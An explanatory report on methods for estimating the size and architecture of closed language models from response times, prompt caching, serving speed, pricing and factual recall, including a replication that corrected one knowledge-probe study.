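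That is the most natural explanation for Sonnet, and it also fits the defaults in the companies' coding tools. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the current Claude models use a million tokens, while OpenAI's Codex shortens the conversation before it reaches 272,000 tokens. But the curve doesn't show which design Anthropic chose. Sliding windows, linear attention and sparse attention could all produce a nearly straight line, and so could giving longer prompts more chips.

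The evidence for Opus is much weaker. Its interval for γ runs from −6.30 to 9.70, which contains Terra's whole interval, including its value of 8.03. The other two fitting methods put the upper limit at 8.33 and 8.24, so they don't exclude Terra's value either. The results are compatible with a straight line, but also with a squared term as large as Terra's. Epoch AI's main text describes Opus as close to linear, but its appendix more accurately calls the result inconclusive.

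A standard significance test detects no curvature in either Claude model, with p-values of 0.71 for Sonnet and 0.70 for Opus. Sonnet's measurements are precise enough to show that its curvature is close to zero, but Opus's are too noisy to tell, with about five times as much random variation and fewer than half as many requests. A regulator would therefore be wrong to treat the lack of significant curvature as proof of linearity for Opus.

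Opus is also slower overall, so the same γ would account for a smaller share of its total delay. A γ of 8 would account for about 30% of Opus's wait at 900,000 tokens, compared with about half of Terra's at 850,000. Comparing γ alone therefore doesn't show how much of a model's work is full attention. A slow chip would also raise γ without any change in the model.

### The change between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol

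Epoch AI later measured three newer OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra's curve also bends clearly upward, with a γ of 11.63 and an interval from 8.62 to 16.24. GPT-6 Sol closely follows GPT-5.6 Sol. The next version, GPT-6.1 Sol, behaves differently:

| Fitted quantity | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| TTFT at about 50,000 tokens | 1.32 s | 2.34 s |
| TTFT at about 850,000 tokens | 17.43 s | 15.14 s |
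| γ | 11.70 | 4.77 |

The newer version is slower on short prompts and faster on long ones, and γ is 59% lower. OpenAI might have replaced some full-attention layers, or it might have kept the architecture and changed the software or the way it spreads a prompt across machines. Outsiders can't tell which it did. Chips that were faster at everything are an unlikely explanation, because they would have reduced β and γ by the same proportion, whereas the figures in the table imply that β rose from about 9.6 to about 11.7.

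They also imply that the fixed delay rose by about 0.9 seconds. Hidden reasoning may be responsible, since customers can't switch it off for GPT-6.1 Sol. A constant amount of reasoning would add the same delay at every length, but it wouldn't explain the lower γ. Epoch AI gives no intervals for these two models, so the size of the fall in γ is uncertain.

A change like this would give a regulator good reason to ask questions. If OpenAI had said the two versions share an architecture, the timings wouldn't disprove it, but OpenAI should be able to explain what else had changed.

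### Estimating depth with NightVision

Epoch AI treats the growth in delay as a clue to the attention design. NightVision, the method of Ellis and colleagues, assumes a design and uses the growth to count layers. If every layer uses full attention, each one adds the same amount of work, and for long prompts the delay should follow this relation:

TTFT ≈ c × L × ℓ² × d + fixed delay

L is the depth, ℓ the number of tokens in the prompt and d the width. The constant c depends on the hardware and software, and the researchers estimate it by timing open models whose depth and width they know. For an unknown model, they measure how fast the delay grows with ℓ², then divide by c and by the width they already estimated from log-probabilities to get L. The timing takes about 10 million tokens, a tiny fraction of what the width estimate needs.

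Response times give only the product of depth and width. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A model with 64 layers and a width of 2,048 has the same product, so the relation predicts the same delays for both. Someone who assumed half the true width would therefore infer twice the true depth.

To get from depth and width to a parameter count, Ellis and colleagues assume that the unknown model has the proportions of a Llama model. With their default settings, each layer has about 13d² parameters, and the vectors stored for the vocabulary add twice the vocabulary size times the width. The formula works well for Llama 3.1 8B itself:

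- layers: 32 × 13 × 4,096² ≈ 6.98 billion
- vocabulary: 2 × 128,256 × 4,096 ≈ 1.05 billion
- total: about 8.03 billion, which is the correct figure

The formula has no term for the number of experts. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 48 layers and a width of 2,048. Even with both numbers right, the default settings would give about 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to the model's 3.4 billion active parameters but roughly a tenth of its 30.5 billion total. Comparing such an estimate with the declared total for a closed model of this type could seriously mislead an official.

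### NightVision's accuracy

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, Ellis and colleagues report an average error of about 53% in depth and parameter count when the width is already known. When they used their own width estimates, on a somewhat different set of models, the average error was about 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. Some individual errors were much smaller, such as about 16% in depth and 14% in parameter count for Qwen2.5-7B. For models below 3 billion parameters, both errors were often above 100%, probably because attention takes up too little of the total time.

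An average error of 53% is large for a quantity that varies as little as depth. An error of that size would make a 32-layer model look as if it had 15 or 49 layers, and the models in the study have between 16 and 48. Guessing 32 layers for each of the 19 evaluation models with at least 3 billion parameters would have given an average error of about 17%. That guess benefits from hindsight, but 32 is a common choice. The study therefore doesn't show that timing a model estimates its depth better than a guess based on what developers usually build.

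Two of the largest errors, for Granite 3.0 8B and a smaller mixture-of-experts model in the same family, occurred because these models accept only about 4,000 tokens, too few for attention to dominate the response time. Most leading commercial models accept much longer prompts and wouldn't have this problem.

Attention design is a more serious difficulty. The Qwen 3.5 models did not fit the relation that worked for most of the others and needed a separate value of c. Three quarters of their layers use linear attention, so only the remaining quarter adds work that grows with ℓ². With the usual value of c, a 32-layer model of this kind would seem much shallower than it is, because only eight of its layers use full attention. If a model's delay grew exactly linearly, as Sonnet's nearly does, the estimated number of layers would be zero.

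An outsider therefore has to know the attention design to estimate the depth from this measurement, or know the depth to estimate how many layers use full attention. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the model's family before applying the method. This might work if a company is serving a copy of an open model, but a closed model may have a design that no published model shares.

### Correcting for unknown hardware

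An outsider also doesn't know which chips a company uses. Ellis and colleagues tested whether the relation learned on one type of Nvidia chip, the H200, applied to models running on an older type, the A100, and vice versa. To transfer the relation, they calculated a single speed factor from a group of models running on each type of chip. The average error stayed at about 50%.

This correction can give wrong depth estimates for closed models because it treats any overall difference in speed between the two groups as a difference in hardware. If all of a company's models were twice as deep as the open models used for comparison, they would take about twice as long. The correction would count the extra time as the effect of slower chips, and the depth estimates would be half the true values.

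The researchers ran each model on a single chip under their own control and sent it one request at a time. A commercial service may split a model across many chips and handle requests from thousands of customers together. Ellis and colleagues say they have not tested the timing stage on mixture-of-experts models in commercial use or in varied serving environments. Its accuracy on the closed models a regulator would care about is therefore unknown.

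### What caching reveals about the direction of attention

Regulators can also use response times to answer a yes-or-no question about architecture, and the evidence for this is stronger. During prefill, a service stores intermediate results, which make up the KV cache, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* explains. The service can keep these results after a request ends. If the next prompt begins with the same text, it reuses them and answers sooner.

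This works only if attention runs in one direction. Suppose a service has processed "The capital of France is" and then receives "The capital of France has". In a decoder-only transformer, the results for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the service can reuse its results for the first four words. In an encoder, they also depend on later tokens, so changing the last word changes the results for the earlier words and the service has to start again. A speed-up for prompts that share only their beginning is therefore evidence that the model isn't an encoder.

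In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such speed-ups at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They mainly wanted to find privacy leaks, because a fast response can reveal that someone else recently sent a similar prompt. Using prompts of about 5,000 tokens, they compared 250 response times for prompts that shared their first 95% with an earlier prompt and 250 for unrelated prompts. They reported caching only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

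They detected caching at eight providers, including in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which turns a text into a vector that software can use to find similar texts. Embedding models can be encoders or decoder-only, and OpenAI had not published which type this one was. Its responses were faster when two texts shared a beginning but had different endings.

Gu and colleagues also considered whether OpenAI might be returning a stored vector for a similar text. They ruled this out because the vector changed whenever the text's ending changed. Assuming the model is a transformer, they concluded that it is decoder-only.

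This conclusion is more reliable than a depth estimate because it depends only on whether a speed-up exists. The researchers didn't have to know how fast the hardware was or how the delay relates to the model's size. However, virtually all chat models are decoder-only, so finding a speed-up in one reveals nothing new about its architecture. On one service that offered Llama models of several sizes, the researchers found no clear link between a model's size and how easily they could detect caching.

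The audit also shows that an outside test can confirm a company's claim about its service. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation stated that users within one organisation share a cache but that different organisations do not. Gu and colleagues found this pattern for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The claim was much easier to check than a parameter count because caching directly affects response times.

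A missing speed-up is much weaker evidence. DeepSeek documented a prompt cache, and its API reported how many tokens came from it, so the researchers knew their prompts were using it. They still found no significant difference in response times. An auditor with only the timings might have concluded that DeepSeek had no cache, or even that its model was an encoder.

After Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations. This closed the privacy leak but did not rule out the architectural test, which requires only a cache within one account. Gu and colleagues note that a company could prevent the test by turning caching off or delaying the faster responses.

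### Queues, routing, hardware and caches

Averaging over many requests reduces random delays, but it can't remove a delay that depends on the length of the prompt. If long prompts regularly wait longer for a free machine, the extra waiting becomes part of the curve and could be mistaken for attention computation. Epoch AI's shuffled rounds protect against busy periods, which affect prompts of every length, but not against a service that queues long and short prompts separately. Epoch AI's working hypothesis is that much of the noise comes from queueing and routing, but it can't check this because it has no access to the companies' records.

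Routing can have a similar effect. A company might send prompts above a certain length to a different group of servers, and a smooth curve fitted to all the results would mix the speeds of both groups. Caches may also differ between servers. Gu and colleagues had to send a text to OpenAI's embedding model 25 times to detect caching, possibly because OpenAI distributed the requests at random among servers with separate caches.

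The servers may not all use the same chips. Gu and colleagues noticed that some unusually slow responses from the embedding model contained slightly different vectors. Another type of chip may have processed them, since chips can round numbers differently. The type of chip also affects how easy a cache is to detect. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), a paper on preventing leaks through shared caches, compares Nvidia's A100 with the newer H100. The H100 processes uncached text so much faster that caching a prompt saves less time. Upgrading chips could therefore make the speed-up from caching harder to detect, even if the model stayed the same.

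Caching can also distort studies of long prompts. If a service reuses stored results for most of a prompt, the delay grows much less than it should, and a model with full attention could appear to have a more efficient design. Epoch AI prevented this by placing a new number after the shared opening of every prompt, so the service couldn't reuse anything beyond it. It then confirmed that each response listed the expected number of cached tokens, although that figure comes from the company whose model is being tested.

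## Estimating size from serving speed and price

Larger models generally produce tokens more slowly and cost more to run, so analysts have used output speed and price to estimate the size of closed models. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Neither company has published a parameter count against which to check these estimates.

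### The memory-bandwidth bound

To produce a token, a chip has to read every parameter that the token uses from memory. For a model on a single chip, this sets a minimum time, which Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, uses as a starting point:

time per token ≥ active parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read per second. For Nvidia's H200 it is 4.8 trillion, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each. Reading them takes at least 100 billion ÷ 4.8 trillion ≈ 0.021 seconds per token, so the chip can produce at most 48 tokens per second. With two chips, each reads half the parameters and the limit doubles to 96. Storing the parameters at 4 bits instead of 8 also doubles the limit.

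An outsider has to work backwards from the speed, and the answer depends on what they assume about the chips and the number format. If they measure 96 tokens per second, the bound gives:

| H200 chips | Bits per parameter | Largest possible active size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50 billion |
| 2 | 8 | 100 billion |
| 1 | 4 | 100 billion |
| 2 | 4 | 200 billion |
| 8 | 4 | 800 billion |

These are upper limits. The model could also be much smaller, because a company can choose to run a small model slowly.

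In practice, extra chips help less than the bound implies. The chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and the delay grows with the number of chips. Using a simplified model, Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B would reach its top speed of 234 tokens per second on about 26 Nvidia H100 chips, and that adding more would slow it down.

Erdil also derives a rule of thumb that the best achievable speed of a dense model is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule predicts 135 for 70 billion parameters and 56 for 405 billion, which matched the speeds of leading hosts. The rule is less helpful for inferring size from speed, because if an optimization unknown to an outsider doubles a model's speed, the outsider will underestimate its size by a factor of four.

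### Batching and price

If an H200 costs $3 an hour and reads 100 gigabytes of parameters to produce each token for one customer, it produces 48 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost about $17. To lower this cost, services process many customers' requests together, which engineers call batching. With 100 customers in a batch, the chip reads the parameters once to produce a token for each customer, so a million tokens cost about $0.17. Larger batches stop lowering the cost per token when the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, which by Erdil's formula happens at about 300 customers on an H100.

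A company can make its service faster by using more chips or smaller batches, but both usually raise the cost per token. Unless the company is willing to lose money, the price limits how much it can spend on speed. A model that is both fast and cheap is therefore more likely to be small than one that is only fast or only cheap.

Batching also affects which parameter count the speed reflects. In a mixture-of-experts model, different customers' tokens need different experts. Suppose the router sends each token to one sixteenth of the experts, as in Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, and picks them evenly at random. A batch of b tokens then uses this share of the experts:

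1 − (1 − 1/16)ᵇ

The share of parameters read at each step is 6% for a batch of one token, 64% for 16 tokens and 99.8% for 100, so a busy service reads almost all of them at every step. An outsider who doesn't know the batch size can't tell whether the reading time reflects the number of active parameters, the total number or something in between.

### The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

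Erdil's 2024 estimates used these speeds and prices:

| Model | Output tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (assumed) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion |

Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate how fast and how cheaply H200 chips, at $3 an hour, could serve GPT-4 and hypothetical smaller versions of it. After allowing for a markup, GPT-4o's speed and price fitted a version about an eighth of GPT-4's size. Erdil warned that the result "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion parameters. The range also assumes that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed.

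The estimate for Sonnet is weaker. Erdil acknowledged that, with a very optimized setup, Anthropic might have been able to serve a model as large as GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without losing money. The measurements were therefore consistent with a model of up to 1.8 trillion parameters, and the much lower estimate depended on assuming a large markup.

Erdil also took into account that Sonnet slowed down little with 100,000 tokens of context, but attention design could explain that too. To generate each new token, the chips have to read the stored results for the earlier text as well as the parameters. At that length, the stored results take up 36 gigabytes for Mistral Large 2, according to Erdil's 2025 paper, but only about a sixth as much for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model.

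### Evidence since 2024

The analyst Thompson (2026), who maintains a large table of model sizes, also lists GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters and cites Erdil's figure as an external check. Both estimates use price as an input, so they are not fully independent. An estimate based on GPT-4o's factual recall is more than three times higher.

One company, xAI, has disclosed the size of closed models. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4 (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*). Thompson had already estimated 3 trillion for both earlier models. These matches don't show that output speed is a good guide to size, because the Grok 3 estimate relied mainly on benchmark scores and the number of chips xAI had for training. They also count as only one success, because the Grok 4 estimate followed from xAI's statements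 that Grok 4 was an upgrade of the same base model.

Epoch AI's newer work suggests that the link between speed and size has changed considerably since 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled how fast a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with 1 trillion parameters. In theory, the rack can read 576 trillion bytes per second, so it could read the whole model at 4 bits per parameter in less than a millisecond. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of the earlier Kimi K2.5 and concluded that real systems achieve about 30% of their theoretical bandwidth and lose another 5 milliseconds per step.

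With those corrections, the rack could read about 1.7 trillion parameters per step and still give each customer 100 tokens per second. This estimate ignores the stored results for each customer's text. In 2024, Erdil treated a similar speed as a sign that GPT-4o was far smaller than GPT-4. An outsider who applied the same reasoning to a model running on newer hardware could therefore greatly underestimate its size.

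Epoch AI has since introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and communication as well as their arithmetic. Using the index and chip sales, it found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (*Our latest work*). This research measures how much AI the world's chips can run, not the size of particular closed models. Epoch AI says it knows little about the architecture of today's closed frontier models.

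### The same open model at different hosts

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much speed can vary when size stays the same. It has 117 billion total parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and its weights are public, so many companies sell access to it. The fastest hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* were:

| Host | Output tokens per second |
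|---|---|
| Cerebras | 1,651.8 |
| Eigen AI | 680.7 |
| SambaNova | 678.5 |
| Fireworks | 614.5 |
| Groq | 473.3 |

Another Artificial Analysis comparison covered 16 hosts running the model at a higher reasoning setting. The fastest host was about 30 times as fast as the slowest, and prices differed by a factor of up to 8.9. Someone who assumed identical hardware and applied the memory-bandwidth bound would conclude that the slowest host's model was about 30 times as large as the fastest host's, or about 900 times as large under the square-root rule.

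Custom chips explain part of the difference. Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq design their own, and Erdil reports that a Groq chip can read its memory at up to 80 trillion bytes per second, compared with 3.3 trillion for an Nvidia H100. But Fireworks, which Erdil lists among the hosts using Nvidia hardware, was faster than Groq. The developer of a closed model may not use either the fastest or the slowest of these setups, so the uncertainty could be less than thirtyfold. An outsider would still need to know which setup the developer uses to reduce that uncertainty.

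Server load can even make a smaller model respond more slowly than a larger one. In 2022, Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues timed ten models for *Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models*. AI21's 17-billion-parameter model often took longer to answer than its 178-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model's response times varied more.

The researchers reduced this noise by using the fastest of several attempts. They also corrected for differences in hardware and software by calculating how long each model would take on one standard setup. That calculation requires the model's architecture, so they left out models such as ChatGPT, whose architecture was secret.

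### Speculative decoding and fast tiers

The bound assumes that a service reads the large model's parameters once for every token in an answer. Speculative decoding avoids this. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces. If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per step as:

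(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and five drafted tokens, speculative decoding produces about 3.4 tokens for each reading of the large model's weights. The gain in speed is smaller because drafting takes time. Erdil calculates that speculative decoding would raise Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a similar cost per token. Acceptance rates depend on the prompt, so a model's apparent size could change with the text an outsider asks it to write.

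Epoch AI thinks most major API providers probably use speculative decoding. It doesn't change the probabilities of the large model's answers, so customers can't detect it from the text. A regulator would have to ask the company whether it uses the technique and how many of the proposed tokens the large model accepts.

Some companies also sell a faster version of a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro High Speed both score 46 on the intelligence index in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, but the first takes 38.6 minutes per task and the second takes 16.3. If these are the same model, as seems likely from their names and scores, estimating its size from speed would produce two different answers.

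### Estimating size from price alone

Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, tried to infer size without measuring speed. They fitted a curve relating input price to parameter count for models of known size. The fit had an R² of 0.46, which means that size accounted for less than half of the variation in price. They then used separate curves for each year to estimate the sizes of closed models:

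| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | $21.00 | 144,560 trillion | 20,302 to 1,029,328 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 4 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |

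Premoli and colleagues say that the figure for GPT-5.2 Pro is probably wrong, because the model costs far more than those they used to fit the curve. The other results are hard to believe too. GPT-5.4 costs more than GPT-5.2, but its estimated size is less than a sixth as large, because the two estimates come from different years' curves. Thompson's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 5 trillion, well below the bottom of the range in the table.

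Small differences in price have large effects on the estimated size because prices rise much more slowly than size. The estimates imply that doubling the price multiplies the estimated size by four on the 2026 curve and by about eight on the 2025 curve. This would happen even if a company doubled its price only to increase its profit.

Profit margins can easily be that large. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that serving some models cost only a tenth of what customers paid, although the prices also had to cover training. Many open models have competing hosts, which can push prices towards cost. A closed model's developer has more freedom to set the price, so a curve fitted to open models may overestimate the closed model's size if its price includes a higher profit margin.

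Competition between closed models also affects prices. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The software developer Simon Willison noted that their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both cost $8 and $40. Estimating size from price alone would suggest that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the same size and had shrunk by the same amount, when one company may have matched the other's price.

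## Estimating size from the facts and texts a model remembers

A model that answers questions without looking anything up has to store the answers in its parameters, and a larger model has room for more of them. Two studies published in April and May 2026 used this to estimate the sizes of closed models. One tested models on obscure facts, and the other tested how well they continue famous texts. Both methods need only the text of the answers, so they work on services that return no log-probabilities. What a model remembers depends on its training data as well as its size, but not on the company's prices or server load. The test results also depend on how willing the model is to answer.

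### How much knowledge a parameter can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much knowledge small models could store. They trained models from scratch only on biographies of millions of invented people with random personal details. Because the details were random, the models had to memorize them rather than infer them.

The researchers measured knowledge in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and three bits settle a choice between eight. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. With the options that Allen-Zhu and Li used, each biography contains:

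- birth date (one of 67,200): 16.0 bits
- birth city (one of 200): 7.6 bits
- university (one of 300): 8.2 bits
- major (one of 100): 6.6 bits
- employer (one of 263): 8.0 bits

These details add up to about 47 bits per person. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth and width. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters can hold about 200 million bits, enough for the details of about 4 million people. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain combined.

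The figure of 2 bits applies only if the model sees each fact about 1,000 times in training. Other conditions gave different results:

| Condition | Knowledge stored |
|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 bits per parameter |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 bit per parameter |
| Weights quantized to 8 bits | no loss |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 0.7 bits per parameter |
| 32 experts, with 8.8% of parameters active | 1.3 times less |
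| Seven eighths of the training text useless, each useful fact seen 100 times | 20 times less |

The last loss shrank to a factor of two when the researchers labeled the useful text, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia. Two companies could therefore train models of the same size on the same facts and end up with very different amounts of stored knowledge.

Even under laboratory conditions, the capacity depends on how researchers define it. *How much can language models memorize?* puts it at about 3.6 bits per parameter, counting everything a model retains about training data that has no general pattern to learn. The largest models in that study had 1.5 billion parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li's had several hundred million, so both studies tested models much smaller than commercial ones.

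The mixture-of-experts models used less than a tenth of their parameters for each token, but stored almost as much knowledge as dense models with the same total. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a paper on quantized small models, notes that the loss was still only 1.5-fold for facts seen 100 times, and concludes that knowledge depends on stored parameters rather than active ones. A size estimate based on what a model remembers should therefore reflect the total parameter count, which is the number requested on the EU's documentation form.

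Nobody can count everything a commercial model knows, or how often it saw each fact. Researchers therefore compare a closed model's recall with that of open models of known size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied how closely recall follows size in real models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were. For the 16 dense models, they fitted this relation:

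accuracy = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the parameter count, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across four model families and 74 to 94% within a single family. Models in one family usually have similar training data, which probably accounts for much of the difference. An outsider estimating a closed model's size normally has to use the less accurate comparison across families, because the company hasn't published the sizes of its other closed models.

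### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of the company Pine AI used this link to estimate the sizes of closed models. Li argues that developers can find ways to fit better reasoning into a smaller model, but that a model has to store a fact like the founding year of an obscure town because it can't derive it.

Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, with 200 in each. Six "landmark" models determined the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and the last tier contains questions that none of them can answer:

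| Tier | Landmark | Parameters | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | When was the Battle of Hastings? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
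| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | not public | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | none | | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

A correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, with half a point for some partly supported answers. Li averaged the scores within each tier and then across the seven tiers. For 89 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the overall score A rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size:

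A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

N is the total parameter count in billions. The fit had an R² of 0.917. To estimate an unknown size, Li turned the formula round:

N = 10^((A − 0.132) ÷ 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which makes the exponent 3.99 and gives about 9.8 trillion parameters, or 9.7 trillion with Li's unrounded figures. Some of the other results were:

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% prediction interval |
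|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.9% | 9.7 trillion | 3.2 to 28.7 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.0% | 5.3 trillion | 1.8 to 15.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.4% | 4.0 trillion | 1.4 to 12.0 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 64.8% | 3.2 trillion | 1.1 to 9.4 trillion |
| Grok 3 | 62.3% | 2.1 trillion | 715 billion to 6.3 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 720 billion | 241 billion to 2.1 trillion |

Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the rest. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.59 of the true size, and 88% were within a factor of three. In the worst cases, the method estimated about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion, and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

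Two outside facts give the estimates some support. Li's intervals for Grok 3 and Grok 4 both include the 3 trillion parameters that Musk disclosed, though this is a weak test because the top of each interval is nine times the bottom. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are the same model, and Li's estimates for them differ by only 13%.

The formula also makes the estimates very sensitive to small changes in the score. An extra 4.4 percentage points doubles the estimated size. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason before it answered raised its score by 4.9 points, enough to more than double its estimated size. Li reported the higher-scoring version of each model.

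### The replication and the author's reply

Two outside researchers soon reran Li's published code and found a serious discrepancy. The paper stated that a model's score in a tier could be negative, but the code changed every negative score to zero. Suppose a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions in a hard tier right, gets 150 wrong and declines 40. Its score should be (10 − 150) ÷ 200 = −0.70, but the code would record 0.

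This rule, known as flooring, mostly raised the scores of small models, which tend to guess when they don't know an answer. It also increased the size estimates for the largest models, because higher scores at the bottom make the line flatter, so a given lead in score corresponds to a larger difference in size. In a later version of the paper, Li calculated that a tenfold increase in size adds 16.5 percentage points to a model's score with flooring and 29.5 without it. A model that scores 10 points more than another appears 4.0 times as large with flooring and 2.2 times as large without it.

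The two researchers also flagged 131 questions, 9.4% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher. Others were about when a place was founded, but didn't specify which of several places. Most of the flagged questions were in the harder tiers, which matter most for the largest models.

After removing the flooring and the doubtful questions, the researchers obtained very different sizes for the leading models:

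| Model | True parameters | Li's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | not public | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not public | 5.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not public | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion |
| Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion |

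The corrected figure for GPT-5.5, 1.5 trillion, is well below the bottom of Li's interval, 3.2 trillion. That interval reflected how far the open models lay from the fitted line, but not the possibility that a different scoring method would produce a different line. The corrections also worsened the fit, lowering R² to about 0.8 and widening the 90% interval from a factor of 3 in each direction to a factor of 5.7. The researchers took the change as evidence that estimates from this method are unreliable, and didn't present the corrected figure as GPT-5.5's true size.

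Li accepted the criticism in a public reply, explaining that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. Li then recalculated the estimates with different settings. These are some of the results, all for GPT-5.5 without reasoning, which Li had originally put at 8.8 trillion:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Flooring | Calibration models | R² | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
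|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | yes | all 89 | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion | 3.6 trillion |
| 1 point | no | all 89 | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| half a point | no | all 89 | 0.878 | 3.1 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| none | no effect | all 89 | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| none | no effect | 37 mixture-of-experts models | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion | 2.0 trillion |

Estimates of GPT-5.5's size range from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Its size relative to Opus 4.7 also varies, since GPT-5.5 appears to be the same size in one row and five times as large in another. Li concluded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and that its estimates should have been ranges instead of single numbers.

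A good fit to open models is weak evidence that the settings are right. Li originally chose the settings with the highest R², but settings with almost identical R² values, 0.917 and 0.908, give size estimates for Opus 4.7 that differ by a factor of two. A company and a regulator could each choose a defensible scoring rule and reach opposite conclusions about the same disclosure.

Li has since revised the paper, using a cleaned set of questions and 93 open models. Li also dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so that there would be no setting someone could adjust to get a preferred answer. Without the penalty, flooring makes no difference. The new estimates are 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7, less than a seventh of the original estimate for Opus.

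That is a sensible precaution, but it makes a model that declines to answer look as if it doesn't know the answer. Under the new scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. On the revised curve, this gap in scores would make the older model look more than 20 times as large as the newer one. Anthropic may have changed the size too, but the refusals are a much simpler explanation for most of the gap.

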